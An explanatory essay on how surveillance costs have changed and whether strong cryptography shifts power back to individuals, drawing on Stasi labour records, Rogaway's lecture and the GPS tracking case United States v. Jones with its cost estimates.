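# Strong cryptography, the cost of surveillance and the distribution of power

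## The argument and the terms it uses

Surveillance is the systematic watching of people, most often by a state or a company that wants to know what they say, do or plan. Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping information from those who should not have it. Computers now carry much of what people say and do and can copy it at almost no cost, but encryption can make the copies useless to anyone without the key. Since the 1980s, some cryptographers and activists have argued from this that weak systems move power to states and firms, and that strong cryptography moves some of it back. Strong cryptography here means encryption that no adversary could afford to break with any known attack.

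The claim rests on five premises, and a reader could accept some of them and reject the rest.

1. Watching a person once took the working hours of other people.
2. Automation has cut the marginal cost, which is the cost of watching one more person once the system exists.
3. Whoever can watch people gains power over them.
4. Strong cryptography raises the cost of watching again.
5. It does so far more for mass surveillance (collecting information on a whole population or a large part of it, without prior suspicion of each person) than for targeted surveillance (watching particular people whom the watcher chose in advance).

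*The Changing Economics of Surveillance*, a post on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes the writer Cory Doctorow's rough estimate of how much less labour surveillance now takes. The Stasi, the East German secret police, had one informer for every 50 or 60 people it watched. Doctorow reckoned that about a million people working for the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, keep six or seven billion people under surveillance, a ratio approaching one to 10,000. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain from computers, because an informer listened to neighbours and understood what they meant, whereas a person may never read a record in a database.

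### What a fixed budget can watch

That difference calls for two separate costs per person: the collection cost, of obtaining the information, and the review cost, of reading it and making sense of it. Add the fixed cost, which is what the system costs to build however many people it watches, and the model is:

total cost = fixed cost + number watched × (collection cost + review cost)

Turned round, it gives the number of people that a budget can cover:

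number watched = (budget − fixed cost) ÷ (collection cost + review cost)

Take an imaginary agency with $10 million a year. All the figures below are invented.

| Situation | Fixed cost | Collection cost per person | Review cost per person | People watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers follow people and write up notes | $1 million | $80,000 | $10,000 | 100 |
| Software collects, officers still read | $4 million | $10 | $10,000 | about 600 |
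| Software collects and reads | $4 million | $10 | $2 | 500,000 |
| The same, with a cheaper system | $2 million | $10 | $2 | about 667,000 |
| Software reads, but officers must break into each phone | $4 million | $50,000 | $2 | about 120 |

In the second row, collection is 8,000 times cheaper, but the agency watches only six times as many people because somebody still has to read everything it collects. The number of people watched rises sharply once the per-person costs of collection and reading are both low. Halving the fixed cost after that raises the number by a third.

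Encryption raises the cost of collection but not the cost of review, since an agency that gets hold of the readable text can process it as cheaply as before. The size of the increase depends heavily on how many people the agency watches. In the last row, the bill for watching 50 people rises from about $4 million to $6.5 million, which a determined government will pay. For 500,000 people, it rises from $10 million to about $25 billion.

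All of this depends on the agency having to pay again for each person. Suppose it spends $5 million, on top of the $4 million for its software, to find one flaw common to every phone. The cost of collection then drops back to $10 a person, and the remaining $1 million covers some 83,000 people. Exceptional access, a mechanism that lets authorities read what a system otherwise encrypts, also turns a cost per phone into a cost that somebody pays once.

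### Keys, and what they do not protect

*What Should I Know About Encryption?*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, describes encryption as a mathematical process that makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key. A key is in practice a long number. In symmetric encryption, the same key locks and unlocks the message, so the two parties must share it beforehand. Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed in 1976, gives each person a public key and a private key. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can unlock it, so strangers can write to each other in confidence. Most systems use the public-key method to agree on a symmetric key, then encrypt the messages with the faster symmetric method.

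Encryption takes the user a fraction of a second, while the work needed to guess the key doubles with each binary digit added to its length. A symmetric key of 128 binary digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. This imbalance lets a person with a cheap phone withstand a state's attempts to guess the key.

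Encryption in transit protects a message between the user and a service, but the service holds the keys and can decrypt it. A thief on a café's wireless network cannot read the message, but the company can, and so can anyone who breaks into the company or serves it with a court order. The company is therefore a convenient place to collect the messages of millions of people. End-to-end encryption removes that collection point because only the people communicating hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages it carries. EFF's *Communicating With Others* ranks end-to-end encryption second only to talking in person without phones.

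Two things are still exposed. One is metadata, the data about a communication, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. In 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, resolved in *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* to design protocols that make mass monitoring "significantly more expensive or infeasible". It conceded in the same document, The Register (2014) reported, that protocols will always disclose some information that bears on privacy.

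Metadata lowers the cost of surveillance by showing whom to watch. *The Economics of Mass Surveillance and the Questionable Value of Anonymous Communications* (Danezis and Wittneben, 2006) tested this on the mailing-list archives of a large international political network, with 2,338 people on 373 lists. The paper assumed that watching one member of a list exposes the whole list, and it modeled an eavesdropper who picked the people on the most lists not yet covered. Watching 8 percent of the people exposed every list and every membership. Danezis and Wittneben then hid the metadata, so that the eavesdropper saw only how much each person sent. To learn 80 percent of the memberships, the eavesdropper then had to watch about 30 percent of the people instead of 3 percent, and some small, quiet groups stayed hidden until almost everyone was being watched.

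The cost per person therefore varies, although the simple model treats it as constant. Each person under surveillance exposes others at no extra cost, and the people who take precautions cost the most to find. Danezis and Wittneben estimated from their curve that the 1,849 interception warrants issued by Britain's Home Secretary in 2004 affected about 92,000 people. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best, since it assumes that the social network of a whole country is structured like one activist network.

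Messages are also exposed at the endpoint, the phone or computer on which somebody writes or reads them, because they exist there unencrypted. According to Schneier on Security's *Security vs. Surveillance* (2016), computer security is so weak that a skilled, well-funded and motivated attacker will get into any particular machine. Widespread encryption therefore protects far better against bulk collection than against targeted surveillance, and its main effect is to force eavesdroppers to choose targets.

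An endpoint can also fail without any attacker. In March 2025 the US national security adviser, Mike Waltz, set up a group of senior officials on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, and accidentally added the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg. Waltz's phone had stored Goldberg's number under a colleague's name. The defence secretary posted the timing of air strikes on Yemen to the group two hours before they began, and Goldberg could read it without anyone breaking the encryption. Chiodo, Erskine and colleagues (2026), in *We are currently clean on OPSEC*, argue that people say more, and share more sensitive information, when they believe a channel is secure. If so, encryption can make an endpoint failure more damaging.

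### Whose power

The fullest statement of the political argument is *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015), a lecture to the Asiacrypt conference in Auckland. Phillip Rogaway, of the University of California, Davis, told fellow cryptographers that their subject "rearranges power: it configures who can do what, from what". Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about the US National Security Agency (NSA) had led him to this view, and he considered the spread of mass surveillance a failure of academic cryptography.

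Rogaway contrasts two framings of surveillance. The law-enforcement framing, drawn from speeches by James Comey, then director of the FBI, treats privacy as a personal good and security as a collective one, with more of either meaning less of the other. It holds that technology has shifted the balance towards privacy, so criminals hide behind encryption and investigators with valid warrants are "going dark". The second framing, drawn from the cypherpunks and surveillance studies, starts with power. It treats surveillance as a means of control and privacy as a social good as much as a personal one, and holds that people conform when they know they are being watched. It also includes the economic premise that surveilling everyone has become cheaper than working out whom to surveil, which Rogaway supports by citing Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani's hourly cost figures for tracking.

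Both sides agree that encryption raises the cost of surveillance, which is why Comey objected to it. They disagree about who is harmed by that and whether the watchers can be trusted with what they learn. Rogaway's best evidence on these questions is historical. Under J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI directed little of its domestic surveillance at crime and a great deal at political movements, and it used audio recordings to try to drive Martin Luther King to suicide. This history strongly supports the premise that surveillance gives power over the people watched. It is weaker evidence about mass surveillance, because agents and informers did this work by hand and King was a chosen target.

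Rogaway also doesn't think that all cryptography helps the weak. The lecture's most telling example is identity-based encryption, which Adi Shamir proposed in 1984 and for which Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin later supplied a provably secure design. It lets a sender use the recipient's email address as the public key, so there is no need to look one up. But recipients can no longer make their own private keys. A central authority computes each key from the recipient's address and issues it, and can also compute keys that nobody has asked for yet. Anyone who subpoenas or subverts that authority can read everything. Boneh and Franklin pointed out that designers can split the master secret among several parties, though users must then trust those parties not to collude. Rogaway thinks conventional encryption does tend to favour ordinary people, because it is cheap and easy to share, and anyone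 who wants it to serve authority has to build an architecture around it for that purpose.

In the Signal leak, encryption again took power away from a watcher, but the case is awkward because the watcher was an inspector general investigating the people running the Pentagon. Signal could delete messages automatically, and Chiodo and colleagues point out that investigators could not afterwards reconstruct everything the officials had written.

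Earlier writers expressed fewer doubts. Timothy May, a former Intel engineer, wrote *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, a one-page text, in mid-1988 and handed it out at that year's Crypto conference. May (1992) recalled reading it aloud in September 1992 at the founding meeting of the cypherpunks, a group that wanted to protect individual freedom by writing encryption software. He predicted that untraceable dealings between anonymous people would change corporations and the state's ability to tax and control trade, much as printing had weakened the medieval guilds. He admitted that criminals would benefit and foresaw markets for assassination, but held that none of this would stop such dealings from spreading.

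Eric Hughes had a more modest aim. His *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, of March 1993, defined privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world", argued that no government or company would grant it out of kindness, and concluded that "Cypherpunks write code". Hughes also saw that people have privacy only to the extent that others cooperate. Neither manifesto bases its argument on cost. May in particular treats encryption as nearly absolute, which is a stronger claim than the five premises require.

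*Cryptography and Collective Power*, a 2024 paper by the cryptographer Leah Namisa Rosenbloom, examines what happened when organisers used these tools. The clearest success is Operation Vula, the network that the African National Congress ran between 1986 and 1990 to connect activists inside South Africa with those in exile. A member in Cape Town encrypted a message on a computer, turned the result into sound with an acoustic modem, recorded it on a small tape recorder, and played the recording from a public phone box into an answering machine in London. A member in Johannesburg then rang the machine, recorded the sound and reversed the steps. The network ran undetected into the early 1990s. Most of its hard problems had nothing to do with the cipher. For instance, the noise of coins in the pay phone corrupted the data until the activists switched to phone cards.

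In Hong Kong in 2019 and 2020, by contrast, end-to-end encrypted tools lacked features that protesters needed. The protesters feared that police would arrest somebody and read the messages and contacts on that person's phone. Cryptographers had worked hard on forward secrecy, which stops a stolen key from unlocking earlier messages but doesn't protect messages that can be read on a seized phone. Protesters wanted to learn of an arrest at once and wipe the phone remotely, and no end-to-end encrypted tool let them. So they used Life360, a location-tracking app that privacy experts regard as stalkerware, and Telegram, whose group chats are not end-to-end encrypted but could hold 200,000 people when Signal's could hold 1,000. At least one protester wrongly believed that Telegram groups could have end-to-end encryption. This evidence comes from interviews with 11 people, so it shows that such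 failures happened but not how common they were. Rosenbloom accordingly softens Rogaway's claim that cryptography rearranges power, saying that it has the "potential" to do so.

### What would count against each premise

The premise about labour would fail if a state without computers had watched much of its population cheaply, or if law and custom had limited how many people were watched and wages had hardly mattered. A digital system whose staff grows in proportion to the number of people it covers would be evidence against the premise about automation, because it would mean that only collection had become cheap and review still cost as much as before.

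The claim that surveillance gives states power is harder to test, because states that conduct extensive surveillance also have police and prisons, which give them power too. The claim would look doubtful if an agency collected information on millions of people but could neither change their behavior nor identify opponents it would otherwise have missed.

If an agency lost access to the content of messages but continued its surveillance at about the same cost, using metadata, seized phones or purchased data, then encryption would have raised the cost of one method without raising the cost of surveillance overall. The premise that encryption hinders mass surveillance more than targeted surveillance could fail in two ways. Breaking into phones might become cheap enough for a state to do it to everybody, or encryption might thwart detectives with a warrant for one suspect while bulk collection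 continued by other means.

A case could also satisfy all five premises and still count against the political claim if the people encryption shielded were already powerful.

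## The Stasi: watching a population with human labour

The Stasi, or Ministry for State Security, served East Germany's ruling Socialist Unity Party from 1950 until the regime fell in 1989. It experimented with computers from 1969 but did nearly all its watching by hand, in a country of about 16.4 million people. This makes it a good test of the premise that watching a person once took other people's working hours. East Germany is the obvious counterexample to a stronger form of that premise, that mass surveillance was infeasible before computers, since a fairly poor state kept up something very like it for four decades.

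### Who counts as a watcher

The ministry had about 2,700 full-time staff in 1950 and 91,015 on 31 October 1989. The later figure comes from the historian Jens Gieseke's volume in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, a handbook from the Bundesarchiv, the German federal archive. Many of the staff did no surveillance themselves; in the 1980s about 22 percent did guard duty, and others typed, treated patients or looked after supplies. Gieseke puts the share in operational work, broadly defined, at 51 percent, and only 15 percent were case officers. The Bundesarchiv's *Begleittexte zum Foliensatz* (2026), a set of teaching notes, puts the operational share at about two thirds and the number of staff who spied abroad at about 10,000.

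Published counts of informants conflict, partly because the Stasi's own yearly totals survive only for 1983 to 1985 and for 1988. Historians extrapolate the other years from the records of individual districts. On that basis, the Bundesarchiv gives about 180,000 informants for 1989 and over 200,000 for the peak years of 1975 to 1977. The often-quoted figure of 189,000 is for 1988 and comes from the BStU, the agency that kept the files until 2021. Totals of around 600,000 include everyone who informed at any time in the ministry's history. Even the 1989 figure includes people whose main job was not to report on others, since 19 percent of informants handled logistics, such as keeping meetings and messages secret.

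The table takes the 1989 figures and applies the same ratios to a country of 330 million, roughly the size of the United States.

| | East Germany, 1989 | Share of population | Equivalent for 330 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 91,015 | 0.55% | 1.83 million |
| Informants | about 180,000 | 1.10% | 3.62 million |
| Together | about 271,000 | 1.65% | 5.45 million |

That is one staff member or informant for every 60 inhabitants. Doctorow's ratio of one informer to 50 or 60 people is correct only if full-time staff count as informers. For informants alone, the ratio was about one to 91.

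Even so many people could give each inhabitant very little time. If the roughly 46,000 operational staff on Gieseke's count each worked 2,000 hours a year, they had less than six hours per inhabitant annually. The cost in money is harder to establish, and was even for the state's own planners. In February 1989 the head of the State Planning Commission asked the ministry for its total personnel costs. Erich Mielke, the minister since 1957, objected, and two party secretaries declared the request moot, as Gieseke recounts in the Bundesarchiv handbook.

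### Recruiting and running an informant

Recruitment usually began when the ministry wanted information about a particular workplace or circle of people. A case officer drew up a profile of someone who could supply it, looked quietly for people who fitted, and collected reports on them from authorities and associations, often under a false pretext. The officer then opened a preliminary file on a candidate and secretly vetted that person's opinions, career, friends and family. The two met only after this vetting, and the officer usually waited until the second or third conversation to admit working for the Stasi. A candidate who agreed wrote out a pledge by hand, signed it and chose a code name.

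From then on, the officer and the informant met every few weeks. The informant handed over reports and received new assignments. The officer also listened to the informant's personal worries and sometimes brought a small bonus. In most files, the recorded motive for informing is political conviction, but the Stasi's internal studies found that this often concealed a wish for advantage or a fear of refusing.

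The Bundesarchiv notes describe one informant under the invented name Ute Beden. In 1973 a court jailed her mother, who had applied to leave the country, and the authorities put the nine-year-old in a children's home and cut off her contact with her family. In 1980 a leaflet in Madrid named her as someone East Germany was holding against her will. An informant reported this, officers arranged a secret meeting through her headmaster, and in March 1981 she signed her pledge as "Shenja". She informed on others through her student years. The ministry dropped her in 1987, when she married one of its full-time officers, because it expected people to stop confiding in her.

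All this took a great deal of officers' time. If the roughly 13,700 case officers ran all the informants, each would have had about 13 on average. Meeting each informant every three weeks would have meant four or five meetings a week, in addition to vetting new candidates and writing reports.

Informants made collection cheaper because they were already in the factory or the lecture hall and the state did not have to pay them a full wage. China still uses informants alongside its cameras. Most informing in East Germany was mass surveillance in the strict sense. About 71 percent of informants watched some area of life without starting from a suspect, and only 3 percent worked directly against people whom the Stasi suspected of hostile activity.

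### From the letterbox to the card index

The ministry did not need informants to intercept letters, because a single state post office carried the mail and had to cooperate. American telegraph companies similarly handed telegrams to the NSA under its SHAMROCK programme. The archive's publications, including its online document collection, the Stasi-Mediathek, describe the Stasi's procedure in enough detail to reconstruct it.

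1. The post office passed the mail to closed rooms in its 15 sorting offices. These rooms appeared on its books as "Department 12", but Stasi officers in postal uniforms worked there and ordinary postal workers could not enter.
2. The officers looked for anything odd about the outside of an item, compared handwriting, and checked names and addresses against large boards listing people under watch. Under a 1985 order from Mielke, which Stasi-Mediathek reproduces, a unit that wanted somebody's mail watched first had to register that person in the ministry's central records.
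3. A courier took the selected letters to a Stasi building, where staff opened them with steam or by machine.
4. Staff copied or photographed the contents and checked some letters for secret writing.
5. They glued and pressed the envelope shut, removed any traces, and returned it to the post, if possible within twelve hours. Some letters they kept, including those to Western broadcasters.
6. Readers searched the copies for suspicious passages, while other staff filed the connection between sender and recipient in a card index, by name, with details from the police register of residents.

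The card index stored metadata on paper, the same kind of record that the eavesdropper in Danezis and Wittneben's paper used to choose targets. Officers also took about 32 million West German marks from the mail between 1984 and 1989 for the state budget.

In October 1989 the Stasi had 2,192 officers inspecting mail. According to the Bundesarchiv notes, they inspected about 90,000 items a day. One inspector could check the outside of 4,000 to 6,000 items in a shift, and a reader could get through up to 800 letters a day. At that rate, 15 to 23 inspectors could have checked all 90,000 envelopes, so nearly all the officers' hours must have gone into the later steps. Ninety thousand items a day is only one for every 180 inhabitants, so either people posted remarkably little or much of their mail went through with no real inspection.

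The figure of 800 letters looks too high, since it allows only 36 seconds a letter over an eight-hour shift. Arno Polzin, writing in the Bundesarchiv's *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, traces the figure to a thesis by one of the ministry's students. He doubts that anybody could keep up that pace with varied handwriting and an ever longer list of things to look for. In the 1980s the Leipzig district office had machines that could open and reseal up to 1,000 letters a shift. Polzin warns against multiplying that number by the number of districts, because the ministry did not have enough people to run the machines and read the opened letters.

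### More calls than transcripts

Telephone tapping went further towards automation. In the 1960s listeners wore headphones and wrote conversations down by hand, or wound tapes back and forth to separate useful remarks from family news. In 1986 the ministry introduced a standard system that could tap up to five subscribers at once, identify the numbers and record for two hours unattended. Angela Schmole's *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren* gives figures from the tapping department's records. The national total in the table is from the Bundesarchiv's teaching notes.

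| Where and when | Calls tapped | Transcripts or reports | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit, one day in October 1978 | 783 | 189 | 24% |
| All of East Germany, 1986 | nearly 2.6 million | about 170,000 | 6.5% |
| Leipzig district, January to September 1989 | 248,325 | 14,945 | 6% |
| Karl-Marx-Stadt district, same months | 444,000 | 10,266 | 2.3% |

Leipzig had tapped 177,702 calls in all of 1985, so by 1989 its yearly rate had risen by more than 80 percent. A low share of transcripts doesn't prove that listeners had fallen behind, because trivial calls didn't need transcribing. Of the 783 calls in 1978, only 33 yielded something the unit considered operationally significant, including one plan to escape to the West. The comparison between the two districts is stronger evidence, because Karl-Marx-Stadt tapped nearly 80 percent more calls than Leipzig but produced about 30 percent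 fewer transcripts. That is what one would expect if the number of recordings depended on machines and the number of transcripts on typists.

Sources disagree on how many calls the ministry could tap at once. Polzin gives a maximum of 4,000 at the end of the 1980s, while Schmole writes of nearly 20,000 simultaneous taps in East Berlin alone. They may be counting different things, perhaps calls in progress in one case and tapped lines in the other. Polzin writes in the Bundesarchiv reader that the department had far too few staff to analyse what its equipment could take in. It had just over 1,000 people, many of them technicians.

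Domestic taps were also targeted surveillance, because each one required choosing a particular person or number. They could not have covered the population anyway, since most East Germans had no telephone at home. By the end of the GDR, 1.3 million applications for a line were outstanding, and the wait could exceed ten years.

Methods that needed people on the spot were rarer still. The ministry placed about one bug for every six telephone taps, because officers had to enter the room unnoticed and set up a listening post within 300 metres. Secret searches were relatively rare because officers had to keep every tenant and neighbour away from the building until they finished. Following somebody unnoticed usually took several officers. With four officers at a time, following one target around the clock would take 17 or 18 full-time staff, so the ministry's entire operational staff could have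 followed about 2,650 people if they did nothing else.

### What the watching did to people

The Stasi's most elaborate way of using what it learned was *Zersetzung*, or "decomposition", which aimed to paralyse opponents and break up their groups without arresting them. Officers spread rumours of adultery or mental illness, had students barred from exams, and sent informants into groups to stir up jealousy. They might release one detained activist within minutes and tell the others that this person had cooperated. In one case officers kept moving things in a young woman's flat until she withdrew from daily life and sought treatment for what she took to be a nervous breakdown.

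Zersetzung is strong evidence that surveillance gives power over the people watched, since an officer has to know about a friendship to ruin it. But according to the Bundesarchiv notes, the Stasi used Zersetzung relatively seldom, because it took so much time and labour and often had uncertain results. Labour therefore limited what the Stasi could do with information as well as how much it could gather.

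The damage may have outlasted East Germany. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) uses the number of informants in each county in the 1980s to examine whether places with more informants fared worse after German reunification. The Stasi might have recruited most heavily where people already distrusted the government or one another, which would make a simple comparison of counties misleading. The economists therefore compared places on either side of administrative borders, where the density of informants could change abruptly while the local economy and culture changed little. They combined this with instrumental variables, a technique that tries to isolate differences in informant numbers that arose for reasons unrelated to local conditions.

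Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch found that more informants led to persistently lower trust in other people and in institutions. In a 2019 version of the study, they also reported lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. An earlier version, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), used a different method to estimate the economic effects, allowing for fixed differences between counties. It also found more unemployment and less self-employment, along with fewer patents per head and larger population losses through the 1990s and 2000s. The results on unemployment and self-employment are more credible because the two methods agree on them.

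Some doubts remain about the causes. East German districts had their own party leaders and administrations as well as their own Stasi offices, so places on either side of a district border may differ in more than the density of informants. Germans also began to read their files in the early 1990s, and some of the later distrust may come from learning which friends had informed on them. The study compares more heavily watched places with less heavily watched ones, and it measures harm to the people watched, not the power gained by the state. Still, Zersetzung was designed to produce something close to this loss of trust between neighbours.

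### Costly and partial, but not infeasible

Mass surveillance was feasible before computers, but the evidence indicates that it was very costly and its coverage was partial. The Stasi screened mail from people it didn't suspect and kept informants in workplaces across East Germany. BStU wrote that the ministry's staff and informants made it possible to keep all of East German society under "total surveillance", but the figures for letters and telephone calls don't support that claim.

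The cost of labour mattered because almost nothing else restrained the Stasi. East Germany's constitution guaranteed the secrecy of the post, but the ministry ignored it, and in November 1989 the last head of mail control conceded that his department's work had no clear basis in law. The supply of people did limit the ministry. During the détente of the 1970s East Germans had more contact with the West, and the Stasi had more diplomats, journalists and visitors to watch. Its staff grew by 122.9 percent between 1968 and 1982, and the telephone-tapping department by 271 percent. In January 1983, with the economy in trouble, Mielke told his departments not to exceed their existing staff numbers. Staff growth fell from about 4 percent a year to under 2 percent and stopped in 1987.

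The cost of staff therefore limited a state that wanted to watch more people and had no independent court to stop it. This is good evidence for the premise about labour, although the limit was loose. Gieseke notes in the Bundesarchiv handbook that the ministry stood outside normal economic planning, and the 1983 order did not stop it from hiring. The case also does not show what limited surveillance in democracies in the same years. Law or public opinion may have done so long before wages did.

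The Stasi's failures are a less reliable guide to its coverage. The uprising of 17 June 1953 took it by surprise when it had perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 informants, and it then added about 10,000 a year until 1962. In 1989 it had at least twelve times as many informants as in 1953 and had been warning the party leadership for years, but it still could not save the regime. Daniela Münkel, in the Bundesarchiv reader, describes its secret reports on shortages, economic failures and the numbers of people trying to leave. Walter Ulbricht, the party leader in the 1950s, was so angry at the reports on public opinion that the ministry cut them back in 1957. On 13 November 1989, four days after the Berlin Wall opened, Mielke complained to parliament that the leadership had not always heeded what his ministry told it.

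Mielke had every reason to shift the blame, but the surviving reports largely support his account. The party knew a good deal about its citizens' discontent but would not or could not do much about the causes, and reading more letters would hardly have changed that.

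## Following a suspect: GPS tracking and United States v. Jones

The main limits on East Germany's secret police were practical, because no independent court restrained them. The United States had courts and a constitution, but Samuel Alito, a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 2012 that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following somebody for weeks took a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so the police rarely did it.

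Alito was writing about a GPS tracker on a car. Two years later, Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated the hourly cost of each way of following a suspect. Their estimates are a good test of the premise about automation because they cover the same task, finding out where a person goes, with and without machines.

The suspect in the 2012 case was Antoine Jones, whom the FBI was investigating for drug offences. Agents obtained a warrant to put a tracker on his vehicle. According to Willamette University (2011), the warrant gave them ten days to install the device and covered only the District of Columbia, but they installed it on the eleventh day, in a public car park in Maryland. The government therefore had to argue that the agents had never needed a warrant. They tracked the car for 28 days, returning once because the tracker's battery was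 flat. The Congressional Research Service (2012) recounts that prosecutors at the trial used Jones's trips to a stash house to tie him to a drug conspiracy, and he received a life sentence.

All nine justices found that the agents had carried out a "search" under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and usually requires the police to get a warrant. They disagreed about why. Antonin Scalia, writing for five of them, relied on the physical act of attaching a device to somebody's property. Alito and three others thought the monitoring itself was the search. Alito argued that people reasonably expect the police not to log every movement of a car for a month, because in the past the police "simply could not" do so. Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, so that view also had five votes.

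In his majority opinion in *United States v. Jones*, Scalia answered the point about cost by writing that the Supreme Court had never treated mere visual observation as a search, even if watching Jones for four weeks would have taken a large team. If agents may lawfully follow a suspect when it is expensive, it isn't obvious why they should need permission once it becomes cheaper.

### Cost as an unwritten right

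In his summary, *The Cost of Surveillance*, the privacy researcher Soltani recalls that Representative Trey Gowdy asked a witness at a congressional hearing how GPS tracking differs from following someone down the street. Soltani and Bankston, a policy lawyer, took up the question after the hearing. Their answer draws on two legal scholars.

In Harry Surden's theory of structural rights, physical and technical obstacles make some conduct difficult and occasionally impractical. People who benefit from such an obstacle have something that works like a right, although no law grants it. A new technology can suddenly remove the obstacle, ending the protection without a vote by any legislature. Surden advises lawmakers to notice when this happens and replace the lost obstacle with a legal one.

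According to Orin Kerr's theory of equilibrium adjustment, courts strengthen Fourth Amendment protection when a new tool gives the police much more power and weaken it when a new tool helps criminals, so that the balance between police and criminals stays roughly where it was. Kerr thinks courts have done this for generations and are right to.

Neither theory includes a way to measure how far the balance has moved. Another scholar, Paul Ohm, suggested that solving a crime should take as long on average as it did in the past. This standard would be hard to calculate and would seem perverse to most victims of crime. Bankston and Soltani proposed measuring the change in dollars.

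### The price of an hour's tracking

"Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance" bases its estimate on federal agents keeping a continuous, covert watch on a car in a city and its suburbs. An FBI agent of average experience cost $130,962 a year in pay and benefits for 2,600 hours of work, or about $50 an hour. A covert team needed about five agents, placed around the target so that one could follow in any direction. Each car added about $5 an hour in running costs.

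A beeper is a radio transmitter that agents hide on the target's car and follow from a few miles behind. A Stingray imitates a phone mast and picks up the location of nearby phones. With either device, two agents still have to drive after the target. A GPS tracker reports the car's position over a network, so agents only have to fit and remove it. Bankston and Soltani budgeted four agent-hours for this, or $200, plus a $40 monthly service fee. For phone tracking, they used what American phone companies charged the police in August 2009. Sprint charged $30 a month for each target, T-Mobile $100 a day, and AT&T $100 to begin and then $25 a day.

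| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars, one agent in each | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| One car with a Stingray | $105 | $105 | $70,560 |
| GPS tracker | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone company: AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
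| Phone company: T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone company: Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The beeper cut the cost of a five-car pursuit by a little over 60 percent. GPS tracking over 28 days cut it by a factor of 770, because nobody had to be on duty while the car moved. The size of the saving depended on whether a method still needed people on shift. The Stingray did, so it was no cheaper to run than the beeper, even though it was far more sophisticated.

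The saving also depends on how long the tracking lasts. Over a single day, GPS is only about 28 times cheaper than five cars, because a tracker takes the same $200 of agents' time whether it stays in place for a day or a month. The saving is therefore greater for long-term tracking, the kind that worried Alito.

Following one person around the clock for a year costs $2.19 million with a five-agent foot team. A GPS tracker that stays on the same car for the year costs $680, made up of $200 for the agents and $480 in monthly fees. Tracking a phone through Sprint for a year costs $360.

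| Method | Cost per person per year | People followed for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $2.19 million | about 457 |
| GPS tracker | $680 | about 1.47 million |
| Phone company, at Sprint's price | $360 | about 2.78 million |

Even GPS tracking takes a good deal of labour, which the figure does not show. Fitting and removing 1.47 million trackers would keep more than 2,200 agents busy all year, and they would have to reach every car without anybody noticing.

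Bankston and Soltani use the FBI as an example. After the ruling, the Bureau said it had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use and had to get warrants for them or switch them off. Following 3,000 people with five agents each would take 15,000 agents, and in 2013 the Bureau had 13,785. This understates the number needed, because it assumes that each agent works around the clock. If an agent works 2,600 hours a year, keeping five on duty day and night takes about 17 agents. The FBI would have needed about 50,000 agents to follow 3,000 people, and its existing agents could have followed about 820 if they did nothing else. The Stasi would have needed about as many staff for each person it followed.

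The ruling also showed that a court can restore some of the surveillance costs that GPS had removed. Bankston and Soltani cite a news report that, after the ruling, the FBI replaced GPS trackers in many cases with teams of six to eight agents.

### How far to trust the figures

The most serious omission is the cost of review, since Bankston and Soltani priced only collection. A foot team does much of its reviewing while following the target, because the agents see where the target goes and whom the target meets. A tracker produces a list of coordinates that still has to be reviewed. If an agent spent one hour a day on each person's list, review would add $18,250 per person per year. The imaginary billion dollars would then cover about 53,000 people by GPS or about 54,000 by phone. That is still well over a hundred times what the foot teams could manage, but it is a small fraction of the millions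 in the table, and the choice of electronic method now makes little difference. The larger numbers are realistic only if software does the reviewing, and language models may have made that affordable.

Equipment costs matter less. Even if the agency threw away a $1,000 tracker after every 28-day case, GPS would cost $1,240 against $184,800 for the cars, and the estimate for the cars excludes their purchase price. The age of the prices is probably not a serious problem either. Agents' pay has risen since 2013 and electronic tracking is unlikely to have become more expensive, so the gap has more likely widened than narrowed.

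The phone prices, unlike the others in the table, are what the police paid for access to information that phone companies already collected. Sprint's network had to keep track of roughly where each phone was in order to connect calls, so the company had borne the cost of collection before the police paid their $30. This is why three companies could charge $30, $800 and $2,800 for much the same information, and why none of those figures is a good measure of the real cost of tracking one more phone.

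### The rule of ten and its critics

Bankston and Soltani used these figures to derive a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and should require a warrant, if it makes surveillance at least ten times cheaper than the previous technique did. The rule fits the Court's earlier decisions. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court allowed the police to follow a beeper along public roads without a warrant, and a beeper is less than three times cheaper than a covert pursuit. GPS over 28 days is nearly 300 times cheaper than a beeper. The rule would also cover any system for tracking a whole population, because the cost per person of such a system approaches zero as the number of targets grows.

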